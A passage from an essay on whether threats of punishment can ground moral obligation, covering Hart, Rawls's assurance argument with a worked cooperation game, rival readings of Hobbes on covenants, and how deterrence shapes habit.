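Hart pointed out that we can sensibly say someone has an obligation even when there is no chance of catching him, which makes the expected sanction, pf, zero. If Bruno's having an obligation meant only that he would probably suffer for breaking it, his obligation would have vanished once the buyer had died and the receipts had burned.

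Hart thought people could accept a rule without having a moral reason for accepting it. They may do so out of habit, concern for others or a calculation of their own long-term interest. The contrast with the gunman therefore shows that accepting a rule is different from fearing punishment, but not that people who accept a rule have a good moral reason to obey it.

### When the law punishes the wrong things

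In occupied Poland during the Second World War, the German authorities threatened to kill anyone who hid Jews. The threat made hiding a stranger irrational for anyone who cared only about staying alive, but some people hid Jews anyway. Less efficient policing would have been better for the Germans' victims.

Punishment can sustain almost any rule, as Boyd and Richerson's model showed, so the argument for deterrence works only if society punishes the right things. Alexander built this into his example by supposing that the law forbids only clear violations of moral rights. Without that assumption, a tyrant could use the Doomsday Machine as a terrible weapon. Even a well-meaning legislature would pass some bad laws, and the machine would kill people for breaking those just as reliably as for breaking good ones.

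Many wrongs aren't against any law. A man can humiliate his wife every evening, betray a friend's secret or ignore his lonely father without committing a crime. Neighbours may shun him if they find out, but they may also shun someone who has done nothing wrong, such as marrying a foreigner. A legislature could make more of these wrongs crimes, but enforcement would require intrusive policing and would sometimes punish clumsiness as if it were malice. Some wrongs may lie in what a person thinks rather than in what he does. Hegel held that the law can't reach a person's moral convictions, because force has no meaning there.

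If a society did punish all wrongs and nothing else, a selfish man would have a reason to avoid every wrong. But his reason would still be that the law would punish him. If the government started punishing people for telling the truth, he would have the same kind of reason to lie.

### Assuring people who want to be fair

Fair-minded people may want to do their share but refuse to let others exploit them. Hobbes thought that a promise didn't bind someone who had no assurance that the other person would do their part. John Rawls developed the point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that even people with a sense of justice may need a system of penalties, because each may doubt that the others will comply.

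In the card game, for example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a fair-minded player would feel bad enough about exploiting a cooperator that the 5 points would be worth only 2 to her, but wouldn't mind defecting against a defector. If her partner cooperates with probability q, she averages 3q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) from defecting, so she does better by cooperating when q is greater than 0.5.

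Suppose only 40 per cent of players are fair-minded and the rest are selfish. Without a sanction, the selfish players defect, so q is at most 0.4, and the fair-minded players defect too. An expected sanction of more than 2 points for every defection makes the selfish players cooperate. The fair-minded players can then expect cooperation, and they cooperate because exploiting a partner would be unfair. They would do so even if the law exempted them from the sanction, because the threat against their partners is what matters to them.

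So a threat can help to create a moral reason. A fair-minded person may have little duty to pay into a common fund that everyone else is robbing, but she has a duty to pay once the threat gets the others to pay. Some duties, such as the duty not to rob a dying stranger, don't depend on this assurance that others will comply. Assurance also gives a selfish person no moral reason that he would recognise, since he cooperates only to avoid punishment.

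### Can a covenant bind someone against his interest?

On a common reading of Hobbes, people have reason to keep their covenants only because doing so serves their interests. Worsnip argues in *Hobbes and normative egoism* that self-interest explains only why people make a covenant, and that once they have made it, they have an obligation to keep it even when breaking it would benefit them.

He bases this partly on Hobbes's claim that people give up some of their natural liberty when they make a covenant. If Bruno gives up the right to keep Anna's money, he doesn't regain it when keeping the money becomes profitable. Hobbes also thought that anyone who accepts the state's protection thereby consents to its rules, even a clever man who only pretends to agree.

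On this reading, a sanction makes an obligation possible without being the reason for it. Covenants would be void without security, which a government provides by threatening people who break them. Worsnip suggests that even without a government, someone may have an obligation once the other party has performed, because he no longer has anything to fear from her. Anna has already bought the timber and hauled it to the coast, so Bruno would owe her the money even if no one could make him pay.

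Other scholars read Hobbes differently. Thomas Nagel argued that *Leviathan* contains no genuine moral obligation, because a moral obligation must be able to conflict with self-interest. Gauthier and Kavka thought Hobbes justified moral rules by their long-term benefit to the person who follows them. S. A. Lloyd reads Hobbes's moral theory as based on a principle of reciprocity, that it is against reason to do what you would judge unjustified in someone else.

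Worsnip argues that his reading is coherent and faithful to Hobbes, but he doesn't claim that the view is true. He leaves open how making a covenant could create an obligation that outlasts the interest behind it. The reading explains why Bruno should pay even after the evidence has burned if he accepts that his promise binds him, but it gives him no reason to change his mind if he insists that only his own interest counts.

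### Habit and incentives

Aristotle thought that lawmakers make citizens good by forming their habits. Threats can help do this. Someone who stops driving drunk because he fears a breath test may, after twenty years, be ashamed of the idea and no longer need the threat. His children may grow up thinking that nobody decent drives drunk.

Fear of punishment doesn't always turn into a habit of obeying the law. After Britain's drink-driving law of 1967, the fear seems to have faded before many drivers had formed a new habit. A fine can also teach people that they may commit an offence if they pay for it. And if law shapes conscience, an unjust law may teach people to feel guilty about helping a fugitive.

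A defender can avoid these difficulties by saying that the thesis is only about incentives, not about making people good. This is a reasonable position for a legislator, whose first duty is to protect people from harm. A shopkeeper keeps his money whether people refrain from robbing him out of honesty or fear. But the defender can't then also claim to have shown would-be thieves why robbery is wrong.
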